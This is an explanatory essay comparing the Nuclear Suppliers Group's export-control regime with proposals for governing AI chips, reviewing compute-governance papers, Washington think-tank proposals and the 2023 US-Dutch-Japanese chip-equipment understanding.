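# The Nuclear Suppliers Group as a model for controlling AI chips

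## What is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and what would it mean to copy it for AI chips?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an informal group of 48 governments that agree on which nuclear goods to control and on what terms to export them. Since about 2022, researchers and think tanks have proposed something similar for AI chips, the specialised data-centre processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, and for the machines that make those chips. Under this kind of arrangement, known as a supplier regime, the exporting countries would agree on a list of goods and rules for selling them. Each country would then apply the list and rules through its own export controls, which are laws that require a company to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad.

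### From India's test to the dual-use list

The nuclear regime grew out of a clause in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the clause, members may supply nuclear material and specialised nuclear equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only under safeguards, which are accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty's drafters did not specify which equipment counted as specialised. Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to work this out, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The result became known as the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers the safeguards requirement. France, a major exporter, had not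 joined the treaty and took no part.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water, according to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The United States responded by calling together the main suppliers, inside and outside the treaty. In 1975 it began meeting in London with Britain, France, West Germany, Japan, Canada and the Soviet Union, and by 1978 fifteen governments had published guidelines with their own trigger list. In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq had bought ordinary industrial goods that no nuclear list covered and had used them to build equipment that the lists did cover. In 1992 the group added a second list, for dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and in 1994 it adopted the Non-Proliferation Principle, a general duty to refuse dangerous sales.

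The group formally dates from 1975, but Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, argues that it became a working regime only in the 1990s. He draws on British government files, now open for the whole period. In the 1970s the suppliers agreed on a list and on some conditions of sale, but they could not agree to require inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear activities. They also left dual-use goods, which officials then called "grey areas", largely uncontrolled. France was the main obstacle. It regarded any link between exports and the NPT as discriminatory and did not want a nuclear version of the West's Cold War embargo committee. The Carter administration cared most about stopping the reprocessing of spent fuel, which yields plutonium, and pursued that goal in another forum. The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991.

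Pakistan's purchases show the effect of this gap. By 1976 Britain had information that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, electrical devices that commonly run lifts but whose high-frequency versions can also drive uranium centrifuges. No common list covered them. In 1978 Britain had to ask governments one by one to control their own exports, and in the same year Pakistan had working centrifuges. Stewart thinks that if the group had still been meeting, it would probably have handled such goods more systematically. His own files make this less certain, because British officials also avoided the group out of wariness about drawing the Soviet Union into a dispute with Pakistan, a concern that more meetings would not have removed.

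Once political conditions allowed it, a working group wrote the dual-use arrangements in only four meetings over nine months. The Cold War was over, France had decided in 1991 to join the NPT, and Iraq's nuclear program had alarmed other governments.

### The six working parts

The group relies on two common control lists. The Trigger List covers nuclear material and the equipment especially designed to process, use or produce it, such as reactor parts and gas centrifuges. The Dual-Use List covers goods that industry also buys, such as some valves, pumps and lasers. Before adding a dual-use item, participants ask whether proliferators have sought it and whether controlling it is feasible, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They consider how many suppliers exist and how large the non-nuclear market is. Technical experts keep the lists up to date and may suggest dropping an item that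 has become too common to control. One full review began in 2010, took three years and produced 54 amendments.

A state without nuclear weapons can buy Trigger List goods only if it has accepted "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, wherever the material came from. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) counts 182 states with such an agreement. The buyer's government must also promise not to use the goods for explosives, and it needs the supplier's consent before passing on the most sensitive items. For dual-use goods, a safeguards agreement counts in the buyer's favour, but the supplier need not require one. The suppliers did not have to create an inspectorate, because they rely on the IAEA, which is older than both the group and the treaty.

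Signing the treaty, as Iraq had, does not entitle a state to the goods. Under the Non-Proliferation Principle, even if a buyer meets every other condition, a government may approve a transfer only once it is satisfied that the goods will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Since 2004 participants have also agreed to a "catch-all" control, which requires licences for goods on neither list when a buyer may intend them for a nuclear explosive.

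Refusal notices, which the group calls "denial notifications", are meant to stop a buyer turned away by one supplier from simply going to the next. A government that refuses a dual-use sale tells the others, and none of them may approve the same sale without consulting it first. The group's own account of its rules, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes a duty to consult, so the second supplier may still sell afterwards. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's term for this, a "no undercut policy", is therefore a little too strong. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also asks participants for particular restraint in sending the most sensitive nuclear exports to a country when several of them have refused buyers there.

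All decisions require consensus, including changes to the lists and the admission of new participants, so any one of the 48 can block a decision. The group has no secretariat and no general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna keeps the records and sends out the papers.

The guidelines are not legally binding and are enforced only through national law. Each government writes them into its own regulations, and its officials decide on each licence. The group does not vote on licences or, as Reitmann points out, check whether participants apply the rules correctly. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles the dual-use goods, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

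### One machine tool, from application to refusal

Machine tools, which cut metal to shape, are item 1.B.2 on the Dual-Use List. Suppose a manufacturer in a participating country receives a foreign order for a very precise, computer-controlled milling machine. The manufacturer must first find out whether the machine is accurate enough for the list to apply. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) include a detailed test for this. The machine and the measuring instruments must first stand at the same room temperature for twelve hours, and the instruments must be at least four times as accurate as the machine.

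If the machine is on the list, the manufacturer applies to its government for a licence. The licensing officer should obtain a statement from the buyer of how and where the machine will be used, and an assurance that neither it nor any copy will be used in a nuclear explosive or in nuclear work outside IAEA safeguards. The officer then considers whether the machine suits the stated purpose and whether that purpose suits the buyer. Past secret purchasing and earlier refusals count against the buyer, as do weak export controls in the buyer's country, since the machine might be sent on elsewhere.

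Suppose the buyer claims to make plumbing fittings, which need nothing like this accuracy. The officer refuses the licence, and the government notifies the other participants through a secure online system. The buyer then tries a manufacturer in another participating country. Officials there find the notice and must consult the first government before approving the sale. They will usually learn why it refused, and can still grant the licence if they think it was wrong. If the buyer instead goes to a manufacturer in a country that ignores the guidelines, the notice has no force, so the system depends heavily on including every serious supplier.

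### The group's record

It is hard to establish how much the NSG has prevented. The group says that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards, but outsiders cannot check this because, as Maletta and colleagues note, it publishes no figures on licences. In 2022, European Union member states refused 813 licences for dual-use goods of every kind, worth 0.04 per cent of the Union's exports, which suggests that export controls in general stop little trade. The group's lists have spread, though. In 2015 its chair reported that 79 UN member states had adopted nuclear control lists, many more than belong to the group.

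India is the hardest case for the group's defenders. In 2008, at the United States' initiative, the participants exempted India from the full-scope safeguards requirement, even though India had never joined the NPT and the group had been created in response to India's own nuclear test. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities, open the civilian ones to the IAEA, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and follow the group's guidelines. Pakistan has complained ever since that India received special treatment. Both countries want to join the group, but the participants have not reached consensus on admitting either.

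Russia has belonged to the group from the start, first as the Soviet Union, and China joined in 2004. Both have stretched the rules. Between the late 1990s and 2007, Russia sold India nuclear fuel and equipment under two exceptions, one for reactor safety and one for contracts older than the 1992 safeguards rule. China used the second exception in 2004 to supply reactors to Pakistan. Reitmann reports that other participants objected that the old agreements contained no promise to supply anything, but the group cannot overrule a member. More recently, participants have shared less information as relations between them have worsened, and several times since 2022 they have failed to agree even on a public statement after their annual meeting. Developing countries, some of which call the group a "cartel", have long complained that export controls hold back peaceful trade, and China has also taken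 up this complaint.

Still, the group deliberately included rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about much else in 1975, but neither wanted more countries to get nuclear weapons, and excluding either would have left out a large supplier.

### COCOM and Wassenaar

Two other supplier regimes often come up in discussions of chips. One is COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and China from 1950 until they dissolved it in 1994. It never had more than 17 members, and it kept its lists secret. Each member could veto another's sale of the most sensitive goods. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) reports that the United States used this veto more than any other member and also requested the most exceptions.

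The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. It has no list of target countries, Russia is a member, and no member can veto another's individual sales. Like COCOM and the NSG, it works informally, by consensus and through national law. The NSG is closer to Wassenaar than to COCOM because the NSG and Wassenaar both set rules about conduct and let each member make the final decision on its own exports, whereas COCOM's members had an agreed adversary.

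### Where the chips come from, and what Washington did in 2022

An AI chip usually passes through several companies in several countries. A firm such as Nvidia, in California, designs it. Another firm, most often TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates it on a silicon wafer, and the processor is then packaged with fast memory, much of it South Korean. Fabrication depends on chipmaking equipment, above all lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit patterns onto the wafer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced of these machines, while American and Japanese firms lead in equipment for other steps. The finished chips go by the thousand into data centres, whose owners use the computing power themselves or rent it out, sometimes to customers abroad. The small number of firms at the early stages first suggests the idea of a suppliers' group.

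On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most capable AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. The rules covered chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia responded by making versions with slower connections for the Chinese market, and a year later the department rewrote the thresholds to cover those too. It also claimed authority over certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and it limited how Americans could help produce advanced chips in China. It has revised the rules several times since.

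This gave the United States a control list and a law to enforce it, as NSG members have, but it wrote the list alone and targeted a named country, as COCOM had done. To copy the NSG, the United States would have to agree on a list with the other countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, and they would all have to tell each other which buyers they had refused. They would also need a substitute for safeguards, because no international agency inspects data centres.

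## What do researchers on AI compute take from the nuclear regime?

Four papers published between 2023 and 2025 on controlling compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, draw on nuclear precedents. All four mention the NSG, but none proposes copying it. They cite it for a statistic, in a list of precedents or in a footnote, and their plans borrow mainly from the NPT, the IAEA and, in one case, civil aviation. Haydn Belfield, Lennart Heim and Robert Trager each worked on two of the papers, so the agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no authors in common.

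### Why compute is easier to control than data or ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling compute. Its nineteen authors include staff of OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and several universities, including Cambridge. AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. The paper argues that compute is the easiest of these for governments to control, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms supply it.

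Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of AI chips in one place. In early 2024 such a cluster drew up to dozens of megawatts and needed a very large building with its own cooling and power supply. An owner could still hide the cluster underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing.

"Excludable" means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and that two users cannot use the same capacity at once. But anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and the rate at which they exchange data. The American thresholds of 2022 relied on such measurements.

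The paper reports that Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip. Among firms that make advanced chips for other companies, TSMC had about 90 per cent of the business in 2020 and Samsung had the rest. The paper also estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A control list could therefore be short and exclude ordinary electronics, which is harder with the valves and pumps on the NSG's Dual-Use List.

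All this concerns whether control is feasible. The authors do not prescribe a policy, and they say they disagree among themselves about which of the paper's mechanisms would be desirable.

### Chips and centrifuges

An appendix compares training a model with enriching uranium. Mining and milling yield yellowcake, a concentrated uranium powder, which enrichment plants turn into low-enriched uranium for reactors or highly enriched uranium for weapons. Similarly, chipmakers turn raw materials into AI chips, which developers use to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Each process is long, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could monitor it. A footnote adds that because enrichment transforms uranium while training transforms data, a chip corresponds more closely to a single centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

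Sastry and colleagues find the comparison encouraging because governments have tracked uranium for decades, through inspections, serial numbers, remote monitoring and export controls, and few states have acquired nuclear weapons in that time. They think the controls probably deserve some of the credit. That is plausible, though the effect of the controls is hard to separate from that of other causes, such as American security guarantees to allies. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has limits, mainly that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can copy them.

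The paper mentions the NSG once in this argument. It reports that each dual-use good the NSG controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in the chip supply chain have only one. It infers that compute may in this respect be easier to control than nuclear goods. It does not suggest that chip-exporting countries form their own group.

The paper's discussion of enforcement doesn't mention the group either, though a supplier regime might seem to belong there. The nuclear precedent it uses is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until several authorised people act together. The paper describes hypothetical chips that would begin a very large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. It also considers building the export licence into the chip. A small co-processor would hold a signed certificate, which the regulator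 would renew periodically, and without a valid certificate the chip would slow down or stop. An NSG licensing officer has to judge in advance what a buyer will do with a machine, whereas a licence inside the chip would let the regulator act after the sale as well. The paper calls these ideas highly speculative.

### A registry of chips

The proposal closest to nuclear practice is an international chip registry, a record of who owns each controlled AI chip and where it is. Each chip would receive a unique identifier during production, and producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Auditors could then check the record to find where chips had gone astray and who was liable. The proposal does not settle how to mark a chip cheaply without damaging it. One candidate is a "physically unclonable function", which identifies a device by something like a fingerprint.

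A factory could defeat the registry by making unreported chips. Sastry and colleagues think this unlikely, since a new plant near the state of the art would be extremely hard to build. Inspectors could also put instruments on the production equipment of existing plants or look for undeclared purchases of materials. Sastry and colleagues also worry that governments could abuse a registry, because it would give officials a much wider view of private computing. They suggest limiting it to particular chips or large volumes.

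The NSG's procedures focus on the decision before a sale, and its participants notify each other of refusals. A chip registry would track chips after a sale is approved, which is closer to the IAEA's work of accounting for nuclear material.

### Chips for states that accept oversight

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) treats the registry as the first stage of a much larger plan. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, also worked on the paper by Sastry and colleagues. He proposes an International AI Agency that would set safeguards for the most advanced AI systems and monitor whether states comply. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would enforce those safeguards. Its members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states found compliant. A state that later complied could buy them again.

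He expects this to work for two reasons. Chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a state cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. And the companies that act as chokepoints in the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so only a few governments need to take an active part. He thinks these governments would have their own motive to take part, because one that regulates its AI companies strictly will not want to send chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules.

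The plan would advance in four stages. The registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second stage would add a chain of custody with random audits, making the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. Manufacturers would then add security features to new chips. One feature would check a chip's location by sending it a cryptographic challenge and timing the reply, which would take longer if the chip had been moved far away. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last stage.

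Belfield takes his model from the NPT's supply clause, Article III. He mentions the NSG in a footnote that lists comparable regimes, including Wassenaar and COCOM, and again when he repeats the count of manufacturers.

He sees three main risks. First, the agreement would encourage smuggling and the building of rival supply chains, although in 2024 he judged smuggling to be small and rival supply chains to be years if not decades from success. Second, large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent an unequal arrangement, as many states resent the NPT's division between states that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. Third, China might see the agreement as hostile. He replies that existing export controls cut China off, while his agreement would offer it a way to regain access to the best chips. But he also expects the agency to consist of American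 allies, without China. China would then need the approval of a body it had not joined and whose rules it had not helped to write, which makes the offer much less attractive than he suggests.

### A treaty that presumes approval or denial

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would run jointly. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards such systems until developers can build them safely, perhaps for decades. It would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit that several models of 2025 already exceeded. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost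 about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

The export rules depend on the product and the buyer. Sales of AI chips within or between member states have a presumption of approval, so they go ahead unless there is a reason to stop them. Sales of chipmaking equipment between members have no such presumption and need the consensus of an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. The council must weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Sales of chips or equipment to states outside the treaty face a presumption of denial.

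The rule is stricter for equipment because a factory can turn out chips for many years, while an AI chip is useful for only a few. A state could join the treaty, build up a chip industry with imported machines and then withdraw. The NSG's participants have a similar worry about plants that produce weapons-usable material, and their guidelines likewise call for more restraint with the most sensitive exports.

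The draft cites the NSG in a single sentence as one of five precedents for restricting transfers. The others are the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, COCOM and the American chip controls, which it describes as especially relevant. The NSG shows that rival governments can agree on common limits for exports, but it is a weak precedent for how the draft would apply them, because NSG participants have always decided on each licence themselves. Under the draft, a central technical body must authorise every transfer of AI chips, normally with at least 14 days' notice, and each member of the Executive Council can veto that body's decisions. These vetoes are more like those of COCOM, although COCOM's members were allies.

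Scher and colleagues draw more directly on nuclear practice when they discuss Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which many governments do not recognise as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Any supplier regime for chips would also have to deal with Taiwan's status. They accept that the political will for their proposed treaty does not yet exist.

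### Certification on the pattern of aviation

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) look mostly outside nuclear policy. Their models are the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The aviation organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but leaves penalties to national regulators. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of the international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related rules, so a country that wants its airlines to reach the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

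The paper proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states in the same way. Participating states could refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified places, or to export AI chips and other inputs to them. To make enforcement more likely, the organisation could require each state to write these bans into its own law before certifying it. Punishing a violator usually takes political effort, which governments are tempted to leave to others. If the bans were already law, it would take political effort to avoid enforcing them. The paper acknowledges that this arrangement would be harder to launch, and that it might begin to collapse if one major market left.

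Trager and colleagues name the NSG in a footnote as one of four export control regimes. In the text beside it, they recommend that members exchange information about sensitive exports and licensing decisions, as these regimes do, and keep a buyer from "shopping around" for a willing seller. The NSG's version of the second practice is only a duty to consult. Of the four groups of authors, Trager and colleagues have the least to do with nuclear policy, but only they pick out something the NSG does from day to day.

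They are also cautious about nuclear models in general, and would leave the inspection of AI companies mainly to national regulators. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all have nuclear weapons and all want to stop others from getting them, which makes the IAEA easier to govern. Their interests diverge on AI, and some might use international inspections to learn the secrets of a rival's leading companies.

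### Six to 59 manufacturers

The count of manufacturers is the most specific detail that these papers take from the NSG, but it is poorly documented. Sastry and colleagues attribute it to *Nuclear Safeguards, Security, and Nonproliferation*, a 480-page textbook that James Doyle edited in 2019, and give no page number. They do not explain whether "manufacturers" means companies or factories, what year the count refers to, or whether it covered every item on the Dual-Use List. Belfield cites the same book and adds no detail, so his paper does not independently confirm the figure.

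The two papers differ on how concentrated the chip supply chain is. Sastry and colleagues wrote that "some steps" have a single company. Belfield writes in his introduction that many steps have one to three companies, and later, citing Sastry and colleagues, that many have only one.

Even if both counts are right, they measure different things. Vacuum pumps are a finished product, whereas lithography is one step in making a chip. Pump makers also buy parts and materials, perhaps from firms with few rivals, but the count both papers report covers only the makers of the listed goods. A like-for-like comparison would count the makers of finished AI chips, including Nvidia's competitors, such as the Chinese producers that Scher and colleagues mention.

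The count may also use the wrong nuclear list, because it concerns dual-use goods and centrifuges are on the Trigger List. If an AI chip corresponds to a centrifuge, as in the uranium appendix, the relevant number is how many firms make Trigger List goods, which neither paper gives. One could argue that AI chips resemble dual-use goods because they have mostly ordinary commercial uses, but that would weaken the comparison with centrifuges.

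The argument still holds in part, because a country that cannot get past one essential step cannot make the product. The step with the fewest suppliers therefore matters more than the average. One firm makes the most advanced lithography machines, while every dual-use good in the count has at least six makers. This concentration is an advantage for anyone trying to control chips, although Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts think other machines could produce high-end chips significantly less efficiently.

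For a supplier regime, though, the location of manufacturers matters more than their number. Fifty-nine manufacturers pose little difficulty if all their governments apply the same rules, but a single manufacturer outside those rules can undermine the controls on the rest. *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (King's College London, 2016) gives approximate numbers of producers in countries outside the group for a selection of goods. The better argument for chips is therefore Belfield's point that the firms at the narrowest steps of production are all in the United States or in places allied with it, and this argument does not depend on the nuclear figure.

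### A bargain with buyers

The NSG makes rules for sellers, who must refuse a buyer they distrust even if it has met the other conditions. The NPT also includes the buyers. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, and in return keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty's supply clause, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, binds "each State Party", whether or not that state exports anything.

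Belfield's agreement and the draft treaty both follow the NPT in rewarding states that submit to oversight. These states may buy chips, or can at least expect approval, and this access is meant to be their reason for joining. Trager and colleagues expect that a certificate would be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient, since exporting governments would still apply other tests. Suppliers would therefore keep much of the discretion they have in the NSG.

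A suppliers' group for chips could begin with about five governments and a common control list. A bargain with buyers also needs agreed safety standards, inspectors who can check compliance, and enough buyers who think the chips are worth the inspections. The nuclear suppliers could rely on the IAEA for inspections. For chips, Belfield proposes gradually building an agency from the existing network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. He expects this to be slow, noting that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its inspection model.

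## What kind of supplier group do think tanks want, and how far have governments gone?

Washington think tanks have come closer than the compute researchers to proposing a suppliers' group for chips. They mostly start from the failings of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing regime that covers semiconductors. Two of the main proposals, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in 2022 and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2023, do not mention the NSG. Governments have so far agreed on much less than either think tank wanted.

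### Why not use Wassenaar?

All 42 members of Wassenaar must agree before an item goes on its control list, and they usually decide only once a year. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston estimate in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) that adding an item can take up to three years, even in favourable conditions. By then an AI chip may be nearly obsolete. Russia is also a member, and since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 it has been able to block controls that would hurt it. Western governments therefore acted outside Wassenaar to restrict chip sales to Russia.

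Even without Russia, the Wassenaar Arrangement would not meet Washington's needs. Its founding document bars members from directing it against any state or group of states, so they could not openly use it against China. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which all have significant chip industries, are not members.

Removing a member would also be hard. William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, points out in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* (2023) that the Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for expelling anyone. He expects other members would object, leaving "Wassenaar minus three or four" instead of minus one. Some like-minded members have partly worked around the problem by informally aligning their controls on goods that Wassenaar does not list. Allen and Goldston consider this a limited improvement.

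### A wide coalition, a core group or several small ones

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Hideki Tomoshige wrote CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* (2022) soon after the United States introduced its chip controls that October. They feared that Japanese, Korean and European companies would redesign their products to avoid American technology and take over the Chinese market. There was a precedent from the 1990s, when China launched a programme to develop its own chips and Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it sensitive equipment while American regulators were still discussing licence applications from American companies.

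They make four recommendations. First, the United States should persuade allied governments to put long-term security ahead of short-term sales. Second, it should build a coalition wider than Wassenaar that includes chip producers such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel. Members would agree on what to control and give each other advance notice of exports, which goes further than the NSG's practice of reporting only refusals. Third, members should coordinate customs checks and verify who ends up using the goods, so that companies everywhere compete under the same rules. Fourth, the United States should define its own list of sensitive technologies. A 2018 law authorized the Commerce Department to identify them, but four years later it was still unclear which requirements applied to which technologies. Allies cannot easily align with a list that the United States has not settled.

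The first recommendation is the weakest, because it asks allies to give up sales without offering them much in return. CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime* is more realistic about the need for incentives. It notes that the United States tied Wassenaar to a wider effort to engage Russia and the former Warsaw Pact countries, and that side benefits, such as the income Russia earned from cooperation in space, made joining attractive. The equivalent today might be shared intelligence or joint work on new technologies.

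Hannah Kelley, in CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), also begins with the limits of acting alone. In the 1970s the United States dominated commercial nuclear energy enough to keep Taiwan and South Korea from developing their own nuclear facilities. It does not dominate chipmaking equipment in the same way, and needs the cooperation of Japan and the Netherlands. She proposes a new regime, with a core of "techno-democracies", to complement the existing regimes. It could adopt controls against a particular country or against human rights abuses, and coordinate investment screening. Because this would take time, she wants allies to use Wassenaar's experts group in the meantime to coordinate controls among themselves, and to align their licensing policies.

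Kelley acknowledges that allies' differences over China could undermine country-specific controls. The wide range of purposes in the regime she proposes would probably make agreement harder. Reinsch has testified that countries struggle to agree on what matters beyond a few items such as fissile material and stealth technology. Shivakumar and colleagues cite this point to explain Wassenaar's weakness.

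Reinsch favours "mini-regimes", each covering one technology and including only the few countries that produce it. He thinks these would be easier to set up and run. Reinsch, Denamiel and Schleich, in *Optimizing U.S. Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), place such groups inside a larger regime that would also set rules for using the technologies and coordinate state investment. Benson and Mouradian, in *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, compare five options and find no obvious best choice, given their drawbacks. They settle on an "Economic and Technology Security Regime", which would combine export controls with investment screening and joint industrial strategy.

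For chips, the case for the narrow version is stronger. The few producers of the key equipment are allies and can agree on lithography machines without first agreeing on subsidies or human rights. This advantage shrinks if Washington keeps adding goods to the list. Reinsch warns that each addition may bring in more producers whose consent Washington needs.

### Where the NSG does appear

Other think-tank texts mention the NSG, but only briefly. Reinsch's 2023 article lists it among the specialised regimes that followed COCOM, the Cold War embargo committee. His 2024 report with Denamiel and Schleich, as summarised by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, cites the NSG as one of four regimes that have shown exporters can control dual-use goods together. The report also finds that all four are unsuitable for fast-moving technologies because of their membership, scope and decision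 procedures.

In a 2022 article, "COCOM's daughter?", Wolf and Weinstein wrote that allied countries had until recently controlled little beyond the items on those four regimes' lists. They saw an opening for something broader because allies had, for the first time since the Cold War, just changed their laws together in response to a threat from a major power. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025), which CNAS republished in part, credits the NSG with tracking new products that could have nuclear uses and adding them to its lists when warranted. It also says that Russia has weakened the traditional regimes by blocking proposals that their members would normally accept.

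*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), from RAND, another American research organisation, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It mentions the NSG as one of several efforts to restrain transfers of fissile material. Vermeer suggests that a broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI if the technology poses serious risks of widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor and control. AI that is easily accessible but still dangerous might call for something closer to the governance of genetic engineering. He also stresses that governance needs lasting agreement on norms. His point about physical assets supports paying attention to chips, but it is not a recommendation for a suppliers' group.

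### Closer to COCOM than to the NSG

The NSG names no target country, decides by consensus and includes Russia and China. The proposed chip groups are meant to restrict sales to China, so they have to exclude it. Under NSG rules, China as a member could block every addition to the control list. These groups resemble COCOM in membership and purpose.

The proposals resemble COCOM less in how they would make decisions. None of the three main ones asks for the veto that COCOM members had over each other's sales. Shivakumar and colleagues want advance notice, Kelley wants aligned licensing, and Reinsch expects a small group of producers to reach consensus more easily.

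| Group | Members | Target | Decisions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSG | 48 governments, including Russia and China | None named | Consensus on lists; each decides its own licences | National law |
| Wassenaar | 42 governments, including Russia | None; founding document forbids one | Consensus on lists; no veto over sales | National law |
| COCOM | Up to 17, the United States and allies | Soviet bloc and China | Veto over the most sensitive sales | National law |
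| Wide coalition (CSIS, 2022) | Allies and partners, including Taiwan, Singapore and Israel | China's advanced chip sector | Not specified | National controls with joint customs and end-user checks |
| Core group (CNAS, 2023) | "Techno-democracies" | Particular countries or abuses | Not specified | Aligned licensing policies |
| Mini-regimes (CSIS, 2023) | Main producers of each technology | China | Consensus | Not specified |

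An allied group could act quickly and discuss suspect Chinese buyers without Chinese officials present. Its controls would also match Washington's aims. But COCOM's members agreed on their adversary, whereas today's allies sell a great deal to China and disagree about the threat. China has also warned governments against joining the American controls, and its ambassador to the Netherlands said that China "won't just swallow this".

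A group modeled on the NSG could include China, and its rules could then cover Chinese chips sold to other countries, which an allied group cannot reach. Buyers might also resent a country-neutral rule less than one written by the United States and its allies. However, the members would need to focus on a danger that Washington and Beijing both want to prevent, such as terrorists using powerful AI. The United States would have to drop its attempt to keep the best chips from China, or pursue it separately. The NSG is therefore a poor model for current US policy, though it could suit a different one.

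### The understanding with the Netherlands and Japan

The nearest thing to a supplier regime for chips is a deal from late January 2023, in which the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the American controls on chipmaking equipment. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because details remained open, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023). The parties never published the terms, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation.

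The United States had acted first because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because it wanted to show allies that it would bear the costs it was asking them to bear. The move could have failed badly. CSIS judged that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. With that help, American companies would have lost their Chinese sales and gained stronger foreign competitors, with little effect on China's military technology.

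People familiar with the understanding confirmed its two main parts to CSIS. Dutch and Japanese companies would not sell substitutes for the equipment that American companies could no longer sell, and their governments would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China. In 2019 the two countries' companies had more than 99 per cent of the world market for the main lithography machines. The Dutch government had already stopped licensing exports of the most advanced type to China that year, so the lithography restrictions were the easiest part to agree on.

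Each government then acted under its own law, as NSG members do. Japan used its 1949 foreign trade law to require licences for 23 types of equipment. The Netherlands relied on an article of the European Union's export control regulation that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Both announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan began enforcement only in July and the Netherlands only in September.

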